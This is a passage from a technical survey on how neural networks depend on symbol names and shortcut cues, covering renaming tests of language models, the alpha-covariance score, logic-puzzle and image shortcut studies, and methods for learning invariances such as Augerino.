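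An engineer can convert an existing transformer by using one name's vector for "this" and another's for "other". After one pass of fine-tuning, converted models did about as well on larger problems as models of the same design trained from scratch. On the logic task, however, they scored only 70.11%, compared with 95.05% for the full design, because the simplest conversion leaves out the attention between combined streams.

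### Is a new architecture necessary?

Işık and Li argue that neither augmentation nor prompting can remove a model's sensitivity to names, because a standard model stores a different vector for each name. They are right if the goal is to remove it completely, since even the models trained with random renaming sometimes changed their answers when the names changed.

The claim is too strong for most practical purposes. On the data with names in a fixed order, random renaming raised alpha-covariance, which measures how consistent a model's answers are under renaming, from 11–65% to 93–99.6%.

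Ordinary renaming isn't enough for names that never occur in training, because renaming among familiar names lets the vectors of unused tokens collapse. Changes to training can still fix this. Lazić and colleagues found that standard transformers could handle problems made up entirely of new symbols when the token vectors were frozen, or when periodic resets were combined with enough training symbols. Huang and colleagues, whose models deciphered renamed text, went further by giving tokens new random vectors in every sequence.

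An even simpler method is to use ordinary code to replace the names in each problem with randomly chosen names from training. This is like converting the problem to a canonical form, except that the new names are random. Like the Symbol-Invariant Transformer, it requires knowing which tokens are interchangeable. The network then never receives an unseen symbol, as long as a problem has no more names than the network has learned to handle. A special architecture is most useful when data is scarce, when problems have more names than those in training, or when the answer must never depend on the choice of names.

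## Testing whether a trained model relies on names

A model that is accurate on familiar names may do worse with other names, even after training with random renaming. A renaming test can check for this using only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are private.

### Renaming the problem and undoing it in the answer

The test holds one problem fixed and varies its names:

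1. List the interchangeable symbols in the problem.
2. Draw several admissible relabelings and apply each one to the whole prompt, including any worked examples.
3. Collect the model's answer to each version, keeping all settings the same.
4. Undo the relabeling in each answer, so that all the answers use the original names.
5. Compare the answers with the right answer and with one another.

Suppose a problem says that Ann is taller than Bo and Bo is taller than Cy, and asks who is tallest. If the names are changed to Dev, Eli and Fay in one version, the answer "Dev" translates back to "Ann".

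For the comparison between answers, Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol (2024), in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, introduced a score called alpha-covariance:

alpha-covariance = 1 − (|U| − 1)/(|P| − 1).

Here |P| is the number of versions of the problem, and |U| is the number of distinct answers left after undoing the renaming. The score is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they all differ. If ten versions produce four distinct answers, the score is 1 − 3/9, or 0.67.

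Two very different models can get that score:

| Answer after undoing the renaming | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann (right) | 7 | 3 |
| Bo | 1 | 3 |
| Cy | 1 | 2 |
| "Cannot tell" | 1 | 2 |

Model A is right 70% of the time and model B 30%. Alpha-covariance ignores how often each answer occurs, so it helps to also report the share of pairs of versions whose answers agree, which is 47% for A and 18% for B. Alpha-covariance also depends on the number of versions. A model that switches between two answers scores 0.89 with ten versions and 0.99 with 120.

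A consistent model can still be wrong every time. One that always answers "cannot tell" has an alpha-covariance of 1, and so does one that always names the person mentioned last. Researchers therefore have to report accuracy and consistency together.

A model's accuracy and its alpha-covariance can differ widely. Işık and colleagues tested Llama 3.2, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters, on temporal logic. It solved only 24% of the formulas, but its alpha-covariance was 62% to 68%. Işık and Li found the opposite when they tested GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, on propositional logic. It solved 99.73% of the formulas, but its alpha-covariance was 43% with three symbols, 30% with four and 1% with five.

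Five symbols can be permuted in 120 ways, so a score of 1% means about 119 distinct answers. Nearly all of them must have been correct, given the model's accuracy. A formula can have many solutions, and GPT-5.2 gave the same one as the answer key only 25.6% of the time. Some answers may also differ only in the order of their symbols. If the test compares answers as text, a model that always lists its symbols alphabetically will seem to give a new answer for each of the 120 permutations. When a problem has several right answers, the tester should put the symbols in each answer in a standard order and check separately whether the answer is valid.

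Many models also choose their words partly at random, so their answers can change even when the prompt doesn't. Running the original version as many times as there are renamed versions measures how much the answers vary by chance, and only inconsistency beyond that is due to the names.

### Tests that change something else

Renaming among familiar symbols leaves some questions open, and other tests can isolate them.

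Testing on held-out symbols shows whether the model can apply the rule to symbols that weren't used in training. The standard transformers in Lazić and colleagues' work would pass a test on familiar symbols but fail this one.

Another test uses names whose ordinary meaning contradicts their role in the problem, such as the flipped labels that Wei and colleagues used. A model may handle labels like "foo" and "bar" correctly but fail when "negative" is the label for good reviews. If a model fails only this test, that suggests the word meanings it learned in training override the prompt.

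A researcher with access to the weights can replace a word's vector with a random one, as Anand and colleagues did. This also rules out any effect of the word's spelling. The test is severe because a model that has learned a general rule may still fail if the rule only works with vectors like those of real words.

The opposite approach keeps the names and changes the structure. Replacing "taller" with "shorter" in both statements about Ann, Bo and Cy makes Cy the tallest. A model that still answers "Ann" is not using the relation, and may just be naming the first person every time. No renaming test would reveal this. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) applies the approach to programs, with edits that change what a program does but keep it about equally complex.

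### Grade-school math with new names and numbers

GSM-Symbolic, which Gao and colleagues used to test AbstRaL, is the best-known renaming test of language models. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school math questions, and made 50 new versions of each. They then compared 25 models on the original problems and the new versions.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Change in points |
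|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | −11.6 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | −7.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | −5.9 |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | −0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | +1.5 |

The largest drop in the full results, from 50% to 25.6% for Gemma-7b, probably comes from a copying error, because the instruction-tuned version of that model also has a score of 25.6% on the new questions.

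Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning, but most of the drop in accuracy came from changing the numbers. When only the names of people, places, foods and currencies changed, accuracy stayed much closer to the original score. Only the name changes count as relabeling in this report's sense, because a number's size affects the arithmetic.

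Scores also varied across the 50 sets of new questions, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B, which Mirzadeh and colleagues considered striking. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, replied that such variation is expected. If a model has a 79.1% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of about 4 points. The measured standard deviation for Gemma2-9B was 3 points. Most of the models always gave the same answer to the same prompt, so the variation came from the new names and numbers, but occasional arithmetic errors would be enough to produce it.

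The new numbers also tended to be larger. In one question the original total was 62 toys, but the new versions drew it from the range 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often Phi-3.5-mini makes mistakes in addition and estimated its chance of getting all three calculations in this question right. The estimate was 82.1% with the new range and 86.6% with a range that included the original values. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single question. For Llama-3-8B, the range changed the estimate by less than one point.

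*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran 20 of the open models with a statistical method that lets difficulty vary by question. Only eight showed a statistically significant change, and four of those eight no longer did once the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues, who had used a different test, accept that most of their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions.

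One hundred questions are too few to detect small drops reliably, so a model with a non-significant result may still be affected. The follow-up experiments are more informative about the causes. In these, Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples in the prompt, asked for a list of the given quantities before the solution, or had the model write a short program that a computer then ran.

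- Phi-2's drop persisted when the examples were reworded but disappeared when a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests that its problem was calculation.
- Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the model first listed the quantities. It may have had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to which object.
- Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral got worse only with the original prompt format, and larger numbers did not explain it. Długosz and colleagues attribute these two drops to patterns memorized from training data, though they can't rule out extreme sensitivity to formatting.

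All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and are now old. GPT-4o and o1-mini, two of the stronger models of 2024, already showed little or no drop.

### Planning and logic in disguise

Blocksworld is a classic planning problem in which the solver must find a sequence of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which renames the actions and the facts about the blocks. The "deceptive" version uses real words with unrelated meanings, so picking up a block might be called "attack". The other version uses random strings. The prompt still states all the rules, so every problem has the same solution as before except for the names.

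Early models solved almost none of the renamed problems. GPT-4 solved 4.3% of 600 problems with deceptive names and 2% with random ones, according to *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests later extended to newer models. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), no ordinary language model reached 5% on the deceptive version. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, did far better in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), solving 97.8% of the problems with ordinary names, 52.8% with deceptive names and 37.3% with random strings.

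The gap had therefore shrunk a lot by late 2024 but was still large. We can infer little about the models of 2026 from scores this old, but the comparison between the two disguises is still informative. If misleading meanings were the main obstacle, random strings should have been easier, but both GPT-4 and o1-preview did worse with them. Something else about the strings must have caused trouble, such as their spelling or their lack of meaning.

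LINGOLY-TOO (Khouja et al., 2025) is a benchmark built from linguistics competition puzzles, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. It respells the words in a way that preserves those rules, so a model that knows the language can no longer answer from memory. Models generally scored lower on the respelled puzzles. Even a good reasoner would likely score lower if it had also been using its knowledge of the language, so the drop mainly shows how much that knowledge had contributed.

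A more recent paper, *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026), reports that disguising logic questions lowered accuracy by 41% to 49% on average for models that included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the test changes more than the names. One disguise replaces the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 with Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, so solvers have to turn the planets back into numbers before they can look for a pattern. Because of this extra step, the drops can't be compared directly with those from a plain renaming.

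### Renamed variables in code

Programs allow a cleaner test because a computer can confirm that a renamed program behaves the same way. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) asked nine models to predict the output of Python programs. They used 479 programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and 800 short functions from the CRUXEval benchmark. The results, updated in 2026 with newer models, include a condition that renames a variable such as "arr" to a random string such as "eAJMfVcq".

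| Model | LiveCodeBench, original | LiveCodeBench, renamed | CRUXEval, original | CRUXEval, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemCoder | 48.0% | 62.4% | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6% | 76.6% | 59.6% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 98.5% | 86.0% | 87.0% |
| Gemini-3 | 100.0% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 66.2% |

Renaming raised the scores of eight of the nine models on both benchmarks. The scoring method is a more likely reason than the random names themselves, which are unlikely to make programs easier to understand. Most programs had two renamed variants, and the scores count distinct programs, so a model apparently had two chances to get each one right.

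The averages also hide changes in both directions. Qwen2.5-Coder got 19.8% of the LiveCodeBench programs right only after renaming. Its score after renaming was 76.6%, so it got 56.8% right both times and another 5.8% right only before renaming. The result therefore changed for about a quarter of the programs. The same calculation gives less than 3% for GPT-5.2. Testing each model twice on the original programs would show how many of these changes would have happened without renaming.

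Gemini-3 is the exception, and its drop of 31.9 points is hard to explain. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska note that it may have seen LiveCodeBench in training, in which case new names could have stopped it from recognizing the programs. But GPT-5.2 may have seen them too, and its score did not drop. The experiment also stopped each exchange after five minutes, so slow responses could have lowered Gemini-3's score. It will remain unclear whether Gemini-3 depends this much on variable names until somebody repeats the test with several runs per program.

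The drop of up to 70% that Işık and Li cite as evidence of sensitivity to names comes from loop unrolling rather than renaming. Loop unrolling moves the last one or two repetitions of a loop outside it. After this edit, Gemini-3 fell to 29.6% and GPT-5.2 to 29.0%. Such similar scores from two different models suggest that only about 30% of the programs had a loop that could be unrolled and that the rest counted as failures. If so, the edit itself may have done little harm.

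### What a drop can mean

A lower score after renaming may show that a model relies on names, but at least four other things could cause it.

**Chance** is the easiest to check. The tester can rerun the original problems, treat versions of the same problem as related in the statistics, and use many problems instead of many versions of a few, because two hundred renamings of one question show very little about the model beyond how it handles that question.

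**Awkward spelling** especially affects random strings. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) reports that ChatGPT reasoned better about relations with short labels such as "r1" than about relations with garbled names such as "ckxovsaq". Both kinds of label are meaningless, but the model often received the garbled names as separate letters. To control for spelling, a tester can choose replacements that are as common as the original names and split into the same number of tokens. Swapping the names already in the problem is even better, because every version then contains the same tokens.

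**Lost information** is harder to separate from reliance on names, because using a helpful name, such as a descriptive variable name, is often reasonable. It helps to test each problem with its original names, with neutral labels and with misleading words. If accuracy falls with neutral labels and no further with misleading words, the drop is probably due only to the lost information. A further fall with misleading words suggests that the model relies on a word's usual meaning over its definition in the prompt.

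The remaining possibility is that the new task is harder, for example because it uses larger numbers or has planets stand for digits. Letting a computer do the arithmetic removes the difficulty of larger numbers. To account for the difficulty of translating planets into digits, the tester can give the model a separate decoding exercise and measure how often it fails.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati) proposes another control for Mystery Blocksworld, a dictionary that translates the disguised words back. A model that can both translate the words and solve the problem should then do nearly as well as on the ordinary version. If it does well on the disguised version only when given the dictionary, it can solve the problem but depends on familiar words. If it does poorly even with the dictionary, it may have trouble with the translation, so the tester should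 also check whether it can translate a problem without solving it.

Names affect people too. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska cite a 2019 study by Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, which found that people take longer to understand code with shorter variable names. Ivanova and colleagues point out that people also make slips when a familiar problem comes with new numbers. So a drop in a model's performance does not by itself show that the model lacks an ability people have. Showing that would require testing people on the same versions under similar conditions, which few of these studies did. The drop still matters to an engineer who needs a model to work with arbitrary names.

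The clearest evidence of reliance on names comes from small models whose training data researchers control. For example, Goodale and Mascarenhas found a large gap between green and yellow in Lake and Baroni's network. Both colors were single symbols the network had practiced with, and neither had any useful meaning in the task, so awkward spelling and lost information can't explain the gap.

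## Shortcuts that survive the symmetry

A model can give the same answer under every renaming and still rely on a shortcut, as long as the shortcut doesn't involve names. For example, it can pick the most frequent marker in a CNN story. Similarly, the algebra network copied answers from reversed facts, even in groups where order matters.

### Cues that are constant on orbits

Let augmentation replace each example (x, y) with (gx, y), where g is drawn uniformly at random from the group. Assume for now that the answer y contains no names. Let c be any feature that the group does not change, so c(gx) = c(x) for every g. For example, if g renames the people in a story, c could be the number of sentences.

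The pair (c, y) then has exactly the same distribution with augmentation as without it. A rule h that answers from c alone therefore has the same expected loss ℓ:

E[ℓ(h(c(gx)), y)] = E[ℓ(h(c(x)), y)].

The group does remove everything else. Since g is uniform, gx is equally likely to be any member of x's orbit O, whichever member x was. Once the orbit is known, the particular member gives no further information about the answer:

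P(y | gx) = P(y | O).

Training under a group thus removes only the information that distinguishes members of the same orbit. The other ways to impose the symmetry have the same limit. Averaging and consistency penalties don't affect the rule h(c(x)), because it is already invariant. Canonicalization doesn't remove it either, because the canonical form is in the same orbit as the original input and so has the same value of c. If the answers contain names, any equivariant rule survives, because it is right about gx exactly when it is right about x.

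A cue that the group changes can also survive in a weaker form. In the set AA, BB, CD and DC, an A always means "same". After random relabeling with these four letters, A appears in a quarter of the doubles and half of the mixed pairs, so a string containing A is now "different" two times out of three. The presence of A has become a weak sign of the number of different letters in the string, which is constant on orbits.

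### Logic puzzles and the number of rules

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained a network on puzzles that already had relabeling symmetry. Each puzzle gives facts, such as "Alice is smart", and rules, such as "If smart, evil", and asks whether another statement about Alice follows. For each puzzle, a program draws 5 to 30 adjectives at random from a list of 150, and their ordinary meanings do not affect the answer. Every adjective is equally likely to fill any role, as it would be after random renaming.

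The network was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. To show that it was large enough for the task, Zhang and colleagues first set its weights by hand so that each layer applied the rules once. This version solved every puzzle of up to ten steps. They then trained BERT in the usual way on puzzles from two generators:

- The rule-first generator draws facts and rules at random, then works out which statements follow.
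- The answer-first generator decides which statements are true, then draws facts and rules that fit.

Both generators can produce every puzzle in the class, and the correct method is the same for both. The table gives accuracy by the number of reasoning steps.

| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
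| Rule-first | Answer-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answer-first | Answer-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answer-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Answer-first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Training on both generators fixed the failures between them, but a small change to one generator brought the failures back.

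The number of rules is one shortcut that survives the symmetry, because renaming the adjectives doesn't change it. An extra rule can make new statements provable but never makes a provable statement unprovable, so puzzles with more rules more often have the answer "true". In the rule-first data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

To test whether BERT used this cue, Zhang and colleagues discarded puzzles until "true" and "false" were equally common at every number of rules up to 80. On six-step puzzles, the network trained on ordinary rule-first data scored 95.5% on ordinary puzzles and 88.3% on balanced ones. Balancing also raises the share of false puzzles with many rules, which may be harder, so this drop doesn't prove that the network relied on the number of rules, although Zhang and colleagues argue that nothing else can explain it. But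 a network trained on balanced data dropped less, from 97.0% to 94.4%, so the cue probably explains much of the first network's drop. Balanced training also raised accuracy on six-step answer-first puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%, but most of the gap between rule-first and answer-first puzzles remained.

Removing more cues this way quickly increases the number of puzzles the generator has to produce. If puzzles with a given combination of cues have the answer "true" with probability p, balancing keeps all the false puzzles and an equal number of true ones. Only a share 2(1 − p) survives, so the generator has to produce 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many puzzles. Among puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% are true and the factor is about 5.5. Also fixing the average length of the rules raises it to 20, and fixing the number of rules too raises it to about 56. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such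 cues together is infeasible.

Their estimate applies to discarding puzzles. A generator could instead pair each puzzle with a twin that differs by one adjective in one rule and has the opposite answer. Both puzzles would have the same number of facts, the same number of rules and the same rule lengths, which would balance all three cues at once.

BERT is small by current standards and had to answer without writing out any steps, so its scores are a poor guide to today's language models. But the cue comes from logic, so any model trained on randomly generated puzzles of this kind can exploit it.

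### Which of the remaining cues a network learns

Experiments with images show which cues a network relies on when several predict the answer. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time for people and 22.1% of the time for a standard ResNet-50.

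They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which changes the texture but mostly keeps the shape. Training on these images raised the share of shape answers from 22% to 81%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of image and finishing with ordinary photographs raised that accuracy to 76.7%.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes this conclusion. The mixed pictures spread the second object's texture over the background as well as the object, and the texture often contained recognizable parts of shapes. People also answered by clicking on icons of outlines, which may have steered them toward shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept.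 An older ResNet-50 kept 80% after they smoothed away texture and 83% after they shuffled large blocks of the image. It kept only 28% after they shuffled small blocks, which breaks up local shapes. People kept 76% in that test, and a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62%. The two studies disagree about whether to call the cue texture or local shape, but both found that the older networks depended heavily on local detail.

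Artificial datasets make it easier to see why one cue wins, because the experimenter decides how well each feature predicts the label. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used images in which two features, such as color and shape, both predicted the label perfectly, and measured how well a probe could read each feature from the network. Color was easier to read than shape, and shape easier than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks, so training mostly strengthened whatever was easiest to extract at the start. In some cases an easy feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better.

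*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an even stronger preference. In its experiments, one feature separated the classes with a single threshold, while the others needed several thresholds but predicted the label equally well. The networks did no better than chance when the experimenters scrambled the simple feature, but still ranked every example correctly when all the complex ones were scrambled.

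Removing names through relabeling doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the intended relation next. If it is easier to count rules than to chain them, the network may learn to count them first.

### When removing one cue strengthens another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset for telling city cars from country cars, with two known shortcuts. The background and an object next to the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of training images. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls when one or both cues are misleading. Three of the networks used group DRO, which gives more weight to the groups of images on which a network does worst and needs labels for the cues.

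| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for one cue more than doubled the harm from the other.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this pattern with a linear model in which the cues vote. A cue that matches the label with probability ρ has a weight of log(ρ/(1 − ρ)). The model is right when

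weight of the true feature + weights of agreeing cues − weights of misleading cues > 0.

Suppose that two cues, the object and the background, each match the label 95% of the time, and the true feature matches it 90% of the time. Their weights are about 2.9, 2.9 and 2.2. If only the object misleads, the background cancels it out, so the total is 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2 and the answer is right. If training has removed the influence of the background, the total is 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 and the answer is wrong.

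In the worst case, when both cues mislead, removing one still improves the total from −3.7 to −0.7. Likewise, in the car results, correcting for either cue reduced the harm when both misled. The formula also implies that an engineer doesn't have to remove every cue, as long as the true feature outweighs the remaining ones combined.

Alavi added four artificial cues, such as a colored border, to a task in which deep networks distinguished cats from dogs, and tested the networks with every combination of cues removed. Of the statistically significant changes in accuracy, 97.6% were in the predicted direction.

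Li and colleagues also looked for the effect in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining its last layer on restyled images made it rely less on texture, but the gain in carton accuracy with a watermark present grew from 30 to 36 points. This evidence is weaker than that from the cars, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a six-point difference is three images.

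### Edited reviews and a moved coin

An experimenter can also do the opposite of augmentation and change the answer while keeping the cue. Cues that relabeling leaves unchanged can then stop predicting the answer, as they would with the twin puzzles.

In 2020, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked people to edit film reviews just enough to reverse the opinion. Each original and its edit share most of their words, including those about genre, but have opposite labels. Classifiers trained only on the originals did poorly on the edits, and vice versa, while classifiers trained on both sets did well on both.

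Later results were mixed. Joshi and He found in 2022 that this kind of data can teach a model to rely on the words that editors changed and neglect others that matter just as much, and can even strengthen existing spurious correlations. People tend to reverse a review in the same few ways, so the edits cover only part of what makes an opinion positive or negative.

Langosco and colleagues described a similar problem in reinforcement learning in 2022. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game with program-generated levels, and rewarded it for reaching a coin. The layouts and backgrounds varied between training levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent missed the coin much less often after training with the coin placed at random in as few as 2% of the levels, the only ones in which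 running to the end was different from getting the coin.

### How a word becomes a cue

Some cues come from the habits of whoever or whatever produced the data. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) studied Olmo-3-7B, a language model with public training data. In a late stage of its training, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples start with "Okay", and starting the model's answer with that word makes the model more likely to work through a problem.

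To test whether the data caused this, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that stage and retrained the model. When they started its answers with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition-style math questions. Without the replacement, the same opening gave 2.4%. In another run, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose". Accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" then rose from 6% to 17%, close to the 15% with "Think step by step".

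"Okay" kept its effect after the replacement, apparently because the model had learned it in an earlier stage. The effect disappeared only when the researchers also used "Okay" to introduce questions. Accuracy with that opening then fell to 0.2%.

The experiment replaces a word with the same new word throughout the dataset, so the new word becomes the cue, much as a network can memorize new pairings when random labels are fixed. Drawing a different opening word for each document should prevent any one word from becoming the cue, but it would not remove other regularities of the synthetic examples, such as their layout.

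### Combining several transformations

Engineers can respond to these failures by adding transformations. A cue survives only if it is constant under all of them, so adding one never lets new cues survive. In the logic puzzles, adding rules about adjectives that appear nowhere else would change the number of rules without changing the answer, so the total count would no longer work as a cue. But a network could still count the rules connected to the question, and removing that cue would take another transformation.

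If a set of transformations linked every puzzle to every other puzzle with the same answer, only the answer would stay constant under those transformations. But writing down such a set requires already knowing how to solve the puzzles.

Combining transformations helps, but they can interfere with each other. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with transformations aimed at three ImageNet cues. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when each cue is altered.

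| Training | Watermark | Texture | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.4 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Added watermarks | 5.8 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Restyled images | 25.9 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Changed backgrounds | 25.0 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| All three, one classifier | 6.7 | 66.8 | 5.1 |
| All three, separate classifiers | 6.2 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

One classifier trained on all three kinds of image did worse on each cue than the classifier specialized for that cue. The last row shows Li and colleagues' own method, which trains a separate classifier for each transformation and weights their predictions by which kind of change the image seems to contain. It avoids most of the interference, but someone has to list the cues first.

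The training doesn't protect against cues missing from the list. Alavi gave a network eight artificial cues and removed four. When the only misleading cues came from the other four, accuracy was 42.4 points lower than before. In a test on text, Alavi trained a model on 12 kinds of rewriting at once and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts such as counting shared words. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 64.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

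Each added transformation can also change the right answer by mistake. On bird photographs with two cues, background and watermark, removing the background cue brought accuracy on the hardest group to 93.4%. When 5% of the edited training images showed the wrong kind of bird under the original label, that accuracy fell to 63.4%.

### Searching for the cues that remain

As the proof above suggests, a search for shortcuts can start with the features that the symmetry leaves constant, such as lengths, counts, positions and order. If a simple classifier trained on those features alone beats always guessing the most common answer, the data contains a cue. The conventional classifier that Chen, Bolton and Manning built for the CNN questions was a test of this kind.

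The next step is to find out whether the model uses the cue. A second generator for the same task, as with the logic puzzles, can expose reliance on cues nobody has thought of. To test a suspected cue, the tester can edit it without changing the right answer and compare the model's outputs.

Alavi's experiments give two practical lessons about that comparison. The first is to measure the change in the model's score for each answer, not just whether the answer flips. With eight redundant cues, editing one rarely changed the answer because the other seven still supported it. A test based on flips therefore found no cues in three of five runs, while a test based on scores found all eight. The second lesson is to compare each edit with a harmless edit of the same kind, such as replacing one forest background with another. The test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 harmless edits with cruder controls and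 none with matched controls.

A classifier's mistakes can help identify possible shortcuts. Alavi had one model describe the images that a classifier got wrong and those it got right with most confidence, and had another turn the differences into hypotheses. This correctly identified the background and the watermark as shortcuts in the bird photographs. Fixing the problem was harder when an image generator had to make the edits, because only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background.

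In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a program to search each image for a small set of regions whose removal makes the network switch to a competing class. They then train the network on copies with those regions blurred or filled in. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, rose by 18 points for one model. The regions may show real evidence, such as a swan's neck, so a person still has to judge which ones are shortcuts. The search can't isolate a cue spread over the whole image, such as a color tint, because removing a few regions leaves the rest of it in place.

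Ruling out every suspected shortcut does not establish that a model uses the right features. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that standard tests mainly confirm that a model avoids the shortcuts already known. Some shortcuts cannot be identified from the training data alone. For example, if the coin in a game is always at the end of the level, no analysis of those levels can show whether the agent was supposed to reach the coin or the end. Someone has to supply a level where the coin is somewhere else.

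## Working without knowing the relevant symmetry

Training data may not determine a task's symmetry, just as it may not determine the rule. An engineer who doesn't know which relabelings are valid can search the data for a symmetry, impose a likely one as a soft constraint, or collect data from several sources instead. All three approaches rely on assumptions that don't come from the data.

### Two groups that fit the same data

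Suppose that every training input is two different letters from A to D in alphabetical order, and the answer is always the first letter. The six examples are AB → A, AC → A, AD → A, BC → B, BD → B and CD → C. One candidate symmetry is the group of all 24 relabelings of the four letters, applied to both the input and the answer. Another is the group that can reverse the input string but doesn't change the answer.

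The training data fit both the relabeling group and the reversal group. A relabeling can turn AB → A into BC → B, which is correct. Reversing AB gives BA, which never occurs in training, so no example contradicts the reversal symmetry. But the groups disagree about BA. Swapping A and B in AB → A gives BA → B, while reversing the input gives BA → A. The task could be to name the first letter or to name the one that comes earlier in the alphabet. More alphabetical pairs would not show which task is intended, but one labeled BA example would.

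In general, a group G fits a sample of inputs x_i with answers y_i if, for every g in G,

g x_i = x_j implies g y_i = y_j.

This condition does not apply to transformed inputs that fall outside the sample. With photographs, almost any group satisfies it, because no photograph is an exact rotation of another. A search method therefore needs another criterion to choose between groups.

### Augerino

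Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, introduced Augerino, which learns how far to apply each transformation on a list. For rotations, the unknown is an angle θ:

1. The program draws an angle φ uniformly between −θ and θ and rotates the image by it.
2. It computes the network's loss on the rotated image, using the original label.
3. It adjusts θ and the network's weights w together.
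4. At test time, it averages the network's outputs over several rotated copies.

The objective to minimize is

L(θ, w) = E[ℓ(f_w(R_φ x), y)] − λθ²,

where R_φ is the rotation, ℓ is the loss on one example and λ sets the strength of the last term, the regularizer.

One of their tests shows why the regularizer is needed. It uses pictures of two video-game characters, each tilted by up to 45 degrees from upright or from upside down. The label gives the character and which way up it is. Turning a picture by up to another 45 degrees never changes the label, so the network can fit the training data equally well with any θ from 0 to 45 degrees. Within that limit, a wider range may help on new pictures, but it doesn't lower the training loss. Beyond 45 degrees, some upright pictures are turned upside down but keep their "upright" label, so the loss rises.

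The regularizer increases θ with a gradient of 2λθ, so the range grows while the training loss is flat and stops where the loss rises with θ at a rate greater than 2λθ. When the task was to predict the angle of a rotated face, the learned range correctly shrank to almost nothing, because rotating the face changes the answer.

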